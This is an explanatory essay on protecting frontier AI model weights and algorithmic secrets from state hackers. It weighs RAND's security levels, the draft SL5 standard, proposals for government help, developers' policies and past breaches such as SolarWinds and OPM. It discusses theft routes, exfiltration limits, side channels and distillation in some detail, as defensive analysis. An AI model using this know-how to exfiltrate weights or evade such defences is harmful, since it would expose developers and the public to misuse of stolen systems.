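# Whether protecting AI developers from state attackers requires government partnership, and whether partnership gives governments control

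## What is being protected, from whom, and what is the dispute?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Foreign governments have good reason to steal these models, which are expensive to build, cheap to copy, and have capabilities that matter to national security, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A company can hire guards and security engineers, but a state attacker (an intelligence service, or a hacking group that works for a government) has a state's money, legal cover and patience. Some writers conclude that only the national security agencies of the developer's own government can keep such an attacker out. Critics reply that the agencies that protect the models will end up controlling them. Since those agencies belong to the executive branch, which in the United States answers to the president,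 a small number of officials would then control very powerful systems.

AI developers already treat state espionage as a threat. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that developers were recruiting from the intelligence services, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, said in the article that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

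### Weights and secrets

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation with long ties to US national security work, judged the weights most worth guarding because they condense the data, methods and computing power that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

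Whoever takes the file skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and the thief may be able to work it out from the file. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A stolen copy is therefore usable almost immediately. A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own machines, where it can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this on the thief's machines, and it can't recall the copy. By early 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

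Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building and running a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, lists among them techniques for preparing data, training a model, improving it after training, and running it faster or more cheaply. Such methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power a model needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods.

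A stolen method is useful in a different way from a stolen file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who obtained the technique before its publication would not have had a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The rival would still have needed chips, data and good engineers. Someone without these could only sell the method or use it to close a particular gap.

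Weights and secrets also need different kinds of protection. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few machines and watch for large transfers. Most employees who use the model never need to read the raw numbers, so the company can put a narrow software interface between them and the file. Secrets are in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some fit into a sentence or two. Participants in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models are built, could leak through an overheard phone call. Human spying was their top worry, ahead of hacking.

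The main defence for secrets is to divide them up so that each person knows only a part. Guarding files mostly restricts machines, but guarding what researchers know means restricting whom they talk to, where they work and, at the highest levels, where they travel. A government that helps guard this knowledge becomes much more involved in the company's daily operations than one that only helps guard files.

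### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks on model weights into five classes by the resources behind them. It calls these classes "operational capacities" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same classes to algorithmic secrets.

| Class | Rough size of a single operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
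|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
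| OC5 | 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, not countries. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The same intelligence service might assign a team of 100 to attack a developer one year and a team of 1,000 a few years later, if its government came to care more about AI. Whether a company needs SL5 therefore depends partly on what foreign governments want most, which the company is badly placed to guess.

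The definitions are also more hedged at the higher levels. A system at SL1 to SL3 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, and a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of them. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, so even SL5 does not guarantee protection.

RAND based the levels largely on expert opinion. Its researchers interviewed 32 people: 6 government national security staff who specialised in information security, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and 12 others from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The published scores are a rough average of the answers. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest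 level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible, and adjusted the assignments after further rounds of comment.

The result is a set of benchmarks that list the minimum measures a system at each level would probably have. RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a statement that a company "is at SL3" is an assessor's judgement rather than a direct measurement. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level 3, and those placements are also judgements.

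The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The argument for government partnership depends on SL5 being difficult but possible to achieve. If the first group is right, companies need far less help than that argument implies, and if the second is right, the help will not be enough.

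Another limit of RAND's analysis, which bears directly on the critics' worry, is that most of it assumes the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. RAND notes that a company will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. The levels do not measure protection against the home government, which can use court orders or the police, so a developer could in principle reach SL5 and remain fully exposed to its own government.

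### What a rival state would gain

A rival government that stole a frontier model's weights could run the model, train it further for its own purposes and study it for weaknesses, without having done any of the research. It would still need its own chips. Modest hardware can run one copy for a small team of hackers or weapons scientists, but serving a whole economy, or running many thousands of copies to speed up research, takes data centres full of advanced chips, which the United States restricts from sale to China. The stolen model would also fall behind as the developer trained its successors. Stolen methods for developing models would stay useful for longer, provided the rival had the hardware to use them.

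Some of a model's capabilities can leak without a break-in. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, describes a typical case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The practice is common and not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Distillation passes on selected skills, but it cannot reproduce the full abilities of a leading model or remove the need for computing power.

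In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hide where a request comes from, and "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies granted that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that the US government regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and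 model design.

Distillation matters to the question of partnership because securing a model's weights does not prevent it. A company that sells access to a model has to release the model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies look for suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with one another. None of these measures requires an agency to enter a data centre.

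### Two claims and a ladder

The dispute runs together two propositions that need separate treatment.

The *necessity claim* is that a frontier developer cannot reach SL5 without help from national security agencies. The *control claim* is that such help transfers control over frontier systems to executive branch officials.

RAND comes close to making the first claim. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that realising all the measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more tentative about the top levels for algorithmic secrets, where some measures "might" be out of reach without government. Neither study claims that private effort is bound to fail, and "assistance" could mean anything from a briefing to stationed troops. The claim also applies only to SL5, so a company that expects nothing worse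 than OC4 attacks can accept it and still proceed without government partnership.

The claim that developers need government help and the claim that this help gives governments control can each be true without the other. If agencies are indispensable but their help leaves the company in charge, the company has little reason to refuse it. If they are dispensable and their help does bring control, a developer should decline it and pay for its own security. The hard case is when both claims are true, because a country would then have to choose between a serious risk of theft and a concentration of power in a few officials. The claims also need different evidence, since the first depends on engineering, skills and which tasks need a state's legal powers, while the second depends on law, institutions and the habits of governments.

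Much also depends on what "help" covers. The possible arrangements can be ordered so that each gives the agency something it lacked under the previous one.

| Rung | What the agency does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Sends warnings and recommends measures | A working contact |
| Testing | Probes the company's defences or examines its models, with the company's consent | Knowledge of weak points and of what the models can do |
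| Vetting | Checks staff and grants or refuses security clearances, the government's permission for a named person to see secret information | A say in who may do the work |
| Guarding | Posts people or monitoring equipment at the company's sites | A permanent presence and a view of who comes and goes |
| Custody | Holds the weights and the machines they run on | The practical ability to copy the model or switch it off |
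| Control | Decides who may use the system, for what, and whether anyone develops or releases it | The last word |

The September advisory belongs on the bottom rung. Vetting is more sensitive than its place in the middle suggests, because a company can ignore advice or a test result, but a researcher who loses government clearance can no longer do the job. Custody and control can also exist separately. A bank stores its customers' deeds without any right to sell their houses, and a government can forbid the release of a model it has never held.

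The dispute is about whether each level of government involvement leads to the next. Defenders of partnership think that a company and an agency can agree on a level and stay there, with contracts and statutes to hold them to it. Critics think that each level supplies the knowledge, people or dependence that makes the next one easy for the government to reach and hard for the company to refuse. A government with sufficient legal powers might also take control without ever having helped, in which case security assistance would not be the cause. Testing the control claim therefore means asking how much more likely officials are to take control of a developer's systems if they have been protecting them than if they have not.

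## Does the highest level of security need national security agencies?

The best-known argument that the highest level of security needs national security agencies is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner thought that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by about 2027. He argued that on their current course they would in effect be building it for the Chinese government too.

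1. Once foreign governments understand what AGI is worth, stealing it will become their intelligence services' top priority. They will spend billions of dollars on it and accept extreme methods, including raids by special forces.
2. Private companies cannot withstand an effort of that size. An unnamed security expert estimated that China would probably still get the weights even if companies ran a complete crash programme of their own.
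3. Only a government has what the defence requires: the authority to vet staff intensively, the threat of prison for leaks, physical protection for data centres, and the knowledge of state attacks that agencies such as the NSA hold.
4. Developers can therefore secure AGI only with government help.

The forecast of an all-out effort depends on the Chinese leadership grasping what AGI would mean, which Aschenbrenner thought it had not yet done. Until then, in his view, developers only had to stay ahead of the espionage they actually faced. He thought private companies could probably cope with ordinary industrial spying, and pointed to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. On this account, a company needs the government only once a state makes AI theft a top priority, though the company may not know when that happens.

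The claim that private effort must then fail is less well supported. Aschenbrenner lists impressive past operations by state hackers, which show that such attackers are dangerous, but not what a well-funded company could do against them if it tried. For that he relies on a single estimate from an anonymous expert, and he does not say how the expert reached it, how long the crash programme would last or what it would include.

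The same estimate also goes further than Aschenbrenner's initial claim that this level of security is possible only "with government help". In the expert's view, getting the probability of theft down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". Help leaves the company in charge, while a project suggests that the government runs the work. Aschenbrenner gives no separate argument for the stronger claim, and the measures he lists don't support it, because a private company could own a site where all of them were in force. They include data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in shielded rooms, security clearances and constant attack tests by the NSA. He later returns to the weaker claim when he writes of stronger measures "in cooperation with the government".

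Companies already have limited versions of some powers that Aschenbrenner reserves for government. His essay mentions the arrest of a Chinese national over the theft of AI code from Google, so prosecutors can already act when someone steals a private firm's secrets. Laws on classified information cover more cases, such as an employee who leaks to a journalist without meaning to help a rival. Companies can also hire armed guards, although private guards could not be expected to hold off a foreign army's special forces. Companies would find it harder to replace the government's vetting of staff and its knowledge of how states attack.

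### RAND's weaker claim

Aschenbrenner called RAND's study the best public resource on the subject. RAND had written that SL5, the highest security level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require some government assistance. It had not said that a government should run anything.

RAND called SL5 impossible mainly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, so in 2024 an agency could not have bought it either. Companies needed more research before they could serve a model to customers under SL5 conditions. RAND also limited its study to measures that AI companies could take themselves, leaving out government action. It never examined who could supply each item on the list. Its remark about assistance is a single line in a summary, with no supporting argument, although people on both sides of the dispute have relied heavily on it.

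RAND's experts disagreed about particular measures as well as about the top levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered a cap on the data leaving the system extremely useful, while others thought it would ruin legitimate use without stopping thieves. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which ones mattered most. This weakens the claim that government help is necessary, because a measure that only the government can supply may add so little security that a company could do without it.

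### What SL5 requires and who can supply it

SL5 keeps every measure from the lower levels and adds 17 more. Two later documents help show which of them a company could manage alone. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's benchmark into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposed a national programme. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published it.

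RAND grouped its measures by the type of security they provide, but the table below groups the main ones by what a company would find hardest to obtain. It includes staff vetting, which SL5 carries over from lower levels, because the argument for government help depends heavily on it.

| Measure | What it involves | Main obstacle for a company | What agencies could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | The weights sit on machines with no outside connection, and several people approve anything that leaves | Money and slower work | Little |
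| Guarded sites | Several armed guards at all times, nobody alone with the system, frequent searches for tampering | Money | A response to armed attack by a state |
| Protection equivalent to Top Secret | Shielded rooms built to the intelligence agencies' specifications | Money | The full specifications and an outside inspection |
| Security ahead of uptime | Nobody can recover a lost key, and staff never break the rules to fix an outage | Willingness to lose business | Nothing |
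| Search for unknown flaws | A dedicated team of top researchers looks for flaws that nobody has reported | Money and scarce talent | Flaws that agencies know about and keep secret |
| Sealed hardware for running models | A tamper-proof device runs the model but cannot output its weights | New engineering | Guidance on tamper-proofing |
| Hardware verification | Engineers prove mathematically that key components follow their design | New engineering and chip makers' cooperation | Research funding |
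| Defence against side channels | Added noise, delays and constant running times hide what timing or radio emissions would reveal | New engineering | Secret knowledge of attack methods |
| Trusted suppliers | The company builds software and hardware itself or takes it from exceptionally reliable sources | Secret knowledge of who is reliable | A short list of trusted suppliers |
| Vetted staff | Background checks, monitoring and repeat screening | Legal powers and government records | Clearances, or warnings about a named person |
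| Protected staff | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and people with sensitive access | Secret knowledge of who is a target | Warnings of a foreign approach |
| Eight independent layers | Each of eight defences should hold even if the other seven fail | All of the above | Tests by attackers with a state's skills |

A rich company can buy most of the physical and organisational measures. RAND proposed that no more than 50 gigabytes should leave the isolated network each month, and that any disc or drive used to carry data out should hold at most a hundredth of the weights. These limits take discipline and slow research, but they need no state power. RAND also said that companies did not need government accreditation for Top Secret protection. The United States publishes many of the specifications for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, and RAND advised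 companies to consult the government for the rest.

Thiergart and colleagues also let a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify its rooms, but they list whether this gives real assurance as an open question. An officer whose employer is racing to finish a model has more reason to pass a doubtful room than an outside inspector would. That inspector would need to be independent and competent, but would not need to come from an intelligence agency.

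The larger drawback may be the effect on how people work. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, discussed this in *Security* (2025), a talk she gave the year before the standard appeared. She warned that the strict division of information usual in secret US programmes would reduce developers' productivity too much, and she doubted that leading engineers would move to a remote desert site. A government project would face the same difficulties, and perhaps worse ones, because it would have less freedom over pay and hiring.

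RAND's preferred way of protecting a model in use would require new engineering. It is based on the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds a secret key and uses it without revealing it. RAND's version would hold a whole AI model. It would answer questions and could also fine-tune the model, but nobody could extract the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and left many design questions open, such as how thousands of them would exchange data during training.

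Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to provide similar protection by shutting out the computer they are plugged into, so that an attacker who controls the computer still can't read the model. Existing chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on a separate processor, and the security guarantees of commercial chips do not cover physical attacks. A thief might also extract data by combining operations that are each permitted. Chip makers have to settle security features before a design goes to manufacture, so developers must ask for them years ahead.

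National security agencies could speed up work on tamper-resistant chips. According to IFP, the US government has declined to share some of its anti-tamper technology in the past, and it could license or release that technology now. Private firms design and sell the chips, though, and a company that pays them enough and asks early enough could probably get most of what it needs without the agencies' help.

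The case for government involvement is most convincing for vetting staff. In their standard, Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five tiers by how close they are to the model weights. Applicants fill in a private version of the US security clearance form, and for the two highest tiers the company also interviews them and their references. The company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but still call private vetting "inherently limited". An employer can look up court records and call references, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. The standard's first open question is whether private vetting is enough for SL5, and the Task Force lists classified contracts, shared information and new legislation as possible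 remedies.

These remedies would give power to different parties. Part of the difficulty is employment law. California and Illinois, for example, limit how closely employers may monitor their staff, but a legislature could change that without involving an intelligence agency. IFP suggests exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, as a precedent. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that firms handling export-controlled technology have for decades used technology control plans to manage what their foreign employees can see, and argues that AI developers could adapt these plans. Full government clearance would also suit the industry poorly. Thiergart considered the process too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers they could not replace.

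Suppliers pose a similar problem. A company can inspect and test a network card, but ordinary tests may miss changes made by a foreign intelligence service. RAND suggested that the national security community could recommend a short list of trusted hardware providers. Thiergart and colleagues name two further resources that private firms normally cannot get: encryption devices certified by the NSA for classified traffic, and the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the Defense Department obtains chips from approved manufacturers. They describe both as useful "if government cooperation is available". They themselves require encryption devices that meet a lower civilian standard, used in pairs from different makers so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They also leave open whether the civilian standard is enough against the strongest states.

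RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4. It doubled the number to eight at SL5 because the strongest attackers can keep finding flaws that nobody else has found. A company can pay for eight layers, but it is harder to find out whether they are independent, because one undiscovered flaw in a shared component could defeat several layers at once. Only an attacker with skill comparable to that of the strongest attackers could test this by trying to break in. IFP wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unreported flaws, physical intrusion and deception of staff, because commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's methods. A developer might conceivably build an SL5 system unaided, but it would have great difficulty confirming that the system met the standard.

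The claim that agencies are necessary therefore holds, but in a narrower form than Aschenbrenner gave it. The help that only agencies can give is mostly information (about people, suppliers, flaws and foreign plans) and realistic attack tests. On the ladder from advice to control, that help amounts to advice, testing and perhaps vetting. Nothing in RAND's list requires an agency to hold the weights or run the company. The agencies' help would not guarantee success either, since Aschenbrenner's own list of state hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

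### Two plans for getting there

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to adopt it immediately. Its March 2026 draft, version 0.1, therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting systems. Contributors included the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

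The design centres on a network with no outside connections, which may join several sites. Machines can access the weights directly only inside smaller "weight enclaves" within this network. All code that runs in an enclave must be tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on the speed of the outgoing line would make copying the weights impractically slow, even if every other defence failed. Each enclave must fit inside one building, and anything too large for the line must travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede this and ask for better ideas.

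The draft does not make a government role compulsory, but it identifies places where private methods may fall short and says that government involvement "may ultimately be necessary". This is milder than Thiergart's position in 2025, when she said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would require industry and government to work together. The milder wording fits the group's more detailed findings that a company can at least attempt nearly every measure, though it is uncertain whether the private version is good enough.

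How soon developers can reach SL5 may matter more than whether they can do it without government. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the taskforce, judged that by default developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. If government help saved two or three years, it could be decisive without being strictly necessary.

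Nevo's proposal for a national sprint gives the government much more to do. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year programme. The NSA and CISA would help developers audit their software, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund ways to rewrite insecure code and prove it correct. The Commerce Department would trace the supply chain from factory to data centre. Intelligence agencies would report on threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances for key industry staff, so that companies could receive secret warnings. Companies could still control their models under this plan.

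The plan for data centres goes further. Nevo argued that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and that nobody was likely to build one without government support. Under the plan, the Defense or Energy Department would start with small pilot sites and later lead the construction of full-scale ones, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. In the ladder's terms, the government would have at least partial custody.

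The case for the government owning data centres is weaker than the case for it doing the other tasks. Technology companies already spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so cost alone does not justify state ownership. Nevo also argues more generally that the market underrewards security, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind rivals that spend less on security. This is a good argument for public funding or for rules that bind every developer, but it does not show that an intelligence agency has to make the rules. Another RAND report, on governance options for AI security, drew instead on case studies of existing US compliance regimes, in which the government sets requirements and private firms carry them out.

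### What developers have promised

Developers' own commitments mostly don't extend to protection against the strongest states. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists the security of model weights as a common element, but the level of security varies widely. IFP complained in its proposal that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism much more likely.

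Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The safeguards came in numbered levels. In the May 2025 version, the third level required model weights to be highly protected against non-state attackers, and Anthropic left protection against the strongest states to later levels.

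Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that one developer's pause would not make the world safer if careless rivals carried on. It also cited RAND's remark about assistance, so a remark that RAND gave no argument for has affected a leading developer's commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

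Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, applies its strictest security recommendation to AI that can automate research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The policy then recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the possibility of weight theft does not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unconditionally, though it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It plans to complete "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to resist the world's best-resourced attackers.

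Anthropic's policy says that meeting the recommendation would probably mean security roughly in line with SL4. But a model that can automate AI research would be a top priority for the strongest states, and only SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations. Either Anthropic expects less than an all-out effort, or its recommendation falls one level short of its aim. A company that aims for SL4 accepts the risk that such an operation will steal its model in the meantime.

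### Can a commercial model be isolated?

Isolation seems to conflict with how AI companies earn money. Customers use models over the internet, so the machines that run them need a connection, and a company that cut that connection would lose most of its revenue. According to this objection, if SL5 requires isolation, no commercial developer can meet it, even with the NSA's help.

The limits on outgoing data show how sharp the conflict is. Even at SL4, RAND suggested that hardware should limit the data leaving a protected site each year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 billion tokens at four bytes each. The entire site could then average only about 800 tokens a second, far fewer than a popular service produces. RAND's rules allow a company to treat a single machine as a protected site, which would multiply the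 company's total allowance. But a thief who controlled 20 such machines could then, in principle, collect all the weights within a year.

RAND proposed exempting models in production from the isolated network and putting them in the sealed devices described above. If those devices work, an outside connection does little harm, because an attacker can send questions but cannot reach the weights. The devices did not exist in 2024, and in 2025 Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a company could serve a model at all under SL5.

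The Task Force's draft avoids the problem by protecting a different kind of model. Its main case is a developer that is close to fully automating AI research and earns more by using its best model for internal research than by serving it to customers. Researchers and AI systems work inside a network that the public can't reach. To save limited outgoing capacity, the company processes results in the enclave, for example by removing a model's long intermediate reasoning and sending out only the conclusion. Less capable models can then run the experiments elsewhere on the network.

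This answer works only while the company keeps the model to itself. Once it sells access, copies of the weights have to run on connected machines, where they can be protected only as well as an online service can be. A developer could reduce the damage by releasing a model only after it had a better one in isolation, so that a thief always got the older version. But a competitor that released its best model immediately would win customers, and security agencies cannot remove that pressure by guarding a site or vetting its staff. Removing it would take either working sealed hardware or a rule that delayed every developer's releases equally.

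## How well have private companies held out against state hackers on their own?

The best-documented thefts by state hackers happened outside AI, at companies that could afford good security. The table lists four of them alongside three losses by the US government, whose agencies would provide the help Aschenbrenner thinks AI developers need.

| Case | Attacker | Way in | Time before discovery | Who found it | Loss |
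|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Hackers in China | Unknown flaw in a web browser | Uncertain; the wider campaign began in mid-2009 | Google, in December | Source code |
| SolarWinds customers, 2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Malicious code in a routine software update | About nine months | FireEye, a private security firm | Email and files from nine US agencies and about 100 companies |
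| Microsoft, 2023 | Storm-0558, a Chinese group | Logins forged with a stolen Microsoft key | About a month | US State Department | Email from 22 organisations |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Midnight Blizzard, part of Russia's foreign intelligence service | Guessed password on an old test account | About seven weeks | Microsoft | Executives' email, then source code |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Hackers linked to China | A contractor's stolen login | About 11 months | The agency, using a private firm's software | Background-check records on 21.5 million people |
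| NSA hacking tools, 2016 | Unknown; the leakers called themselves the Shadow Brokers | Never publicly established | Uncertain, possibly three years | Uncertain | Working attack tools |
| CIA hacking tools, 2016 | One of the agency's own engineers | Administrator access | About ten months | WikiLeaks published them | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes |

### Google, SolarWinds, Microsoft and Binance

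Google announced in January 2010 that it had been hacked, at a time when few companies admitted such losses. The campaign, later called Operation Aurora, hit at least 20 other large companies. The New York Times reported that the attackers got in by sending an employee in China a message that linked to a malicious web page. They then copied code from the system that handled logins to most of Google's services. According to The Washington Post, they also reached records of US surveillance orders, which could have revealed to China which of its agents American investigators were watching.

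Like most companies at the time, Google trusted computers inside its own network more than those outside it, so an attacker who took over one office machine gained the same trusted access. Over the following years, Google stopped trusting computers just because they were inside the network. *BeyondCorp* (2014), by Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer, describes the new design. A gateway checks the user's identity and the device's condition on every request, and being on the office network gives no extra access. Google also gave its staff physical security keys, which don't work on fake login pages. In 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it made the keys compulsory in early 2017.

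This is good evidence that a rich company can greatly improve its security after a state attack, mostly through its own engineering. Google had some outside help. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the company was turning to the NSA to understand the attack. The redesign also left other routes open. In 2013 Google learned from leaked documents that the NSA had been tapping the links between the company's data centres.

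SolarWinds sold software for monitoring computer networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the machines on which the company built that software and slipped malicious code into its updates from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed a compromised update, and the attackers then picked out the few worth exploiting. The customers had done nothing obviously wrong, and those that updated promptly, as security staff are always told to do, were more exposed than those that did not.

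FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, after the attackers had stolen from it too. Its security team noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account and rang the employee, who knew nothing about the phone. The investigation led back to the SolarWinds update. The government's detection system, EINSTEIN, mainly scanned for known threats and had missed this one. Private experts had missed it as well. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a SolarWinds server in May 2020 and called in Mandiant, then part of FireEye. Nobody recognised the wider operation for another six months.

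President Biden responded in 2021 with an order that set security requirements for software sold to the government. It also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. The Board's harshest report, published in 2024, was about Microsoft.

Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign logins to consumer accounts. Services that trusted the key would accept any login signed with it, so the group could forge logins. The key dated from 2016 and should have been out of use. But Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no alarm for old ones. A separate flaw made the consumer key work on business and government email too. The group read the email of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State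 Department alone.

State Department staff caught the intrusion because they had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access and paid Microsoft for more detailed logs, which many customers lacked. The department did this as a Microsoft customer and needed no secret intelligence about China.

The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture. Microsoft never established how the group got the key. The Board also found that other large cloud companies had safeguards Microsoft lacked, and cited Google's work after Aurora as an example.

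While the Board was still investigating, Russian hackers tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts until one worked. The account belonged to an old test system and did not require a second login check. They used it to take over an old application with broad access to company email, then read the messages of senior executives and security staff to find out what Microsoft knew about the hackers. Microsoft later tied part of its executives' pay to security. The Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

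Both Microsoft breaches depended on neglect that a competent company could have avoided. They show that a company with thousands of security staff can neglect basic precautions for years when its customers don't punish it, but not that private companies are powerless against state hackers. No one can know whether the same attackers would otherwise have found another way in.

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a stronger incentive to defend itself, since a thief could take its customers' money directly. North Korean hackers had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Even so, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in late October 2026, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI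 tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the tool, which belonged to Binance, was new. North Korea is much poorer than China or Russia, so the case suggests that patience and deception can make up for having much less money.

### The government's own losses

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept background-check files that listed the relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts of people who had applied for security clearances. In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security warned OPM about an intruder. OPM watched the intruder for two months before expelling them. According to a 2016 report by the House oversight committee, another intruder had meanwhile entered with a contractor's login and stayed until April 2015. OPM's inspectors had criticised its security for years, and it had been slow to require more than a password. OPM's director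 resigned, and the government later moved background checks to the Defense Department.

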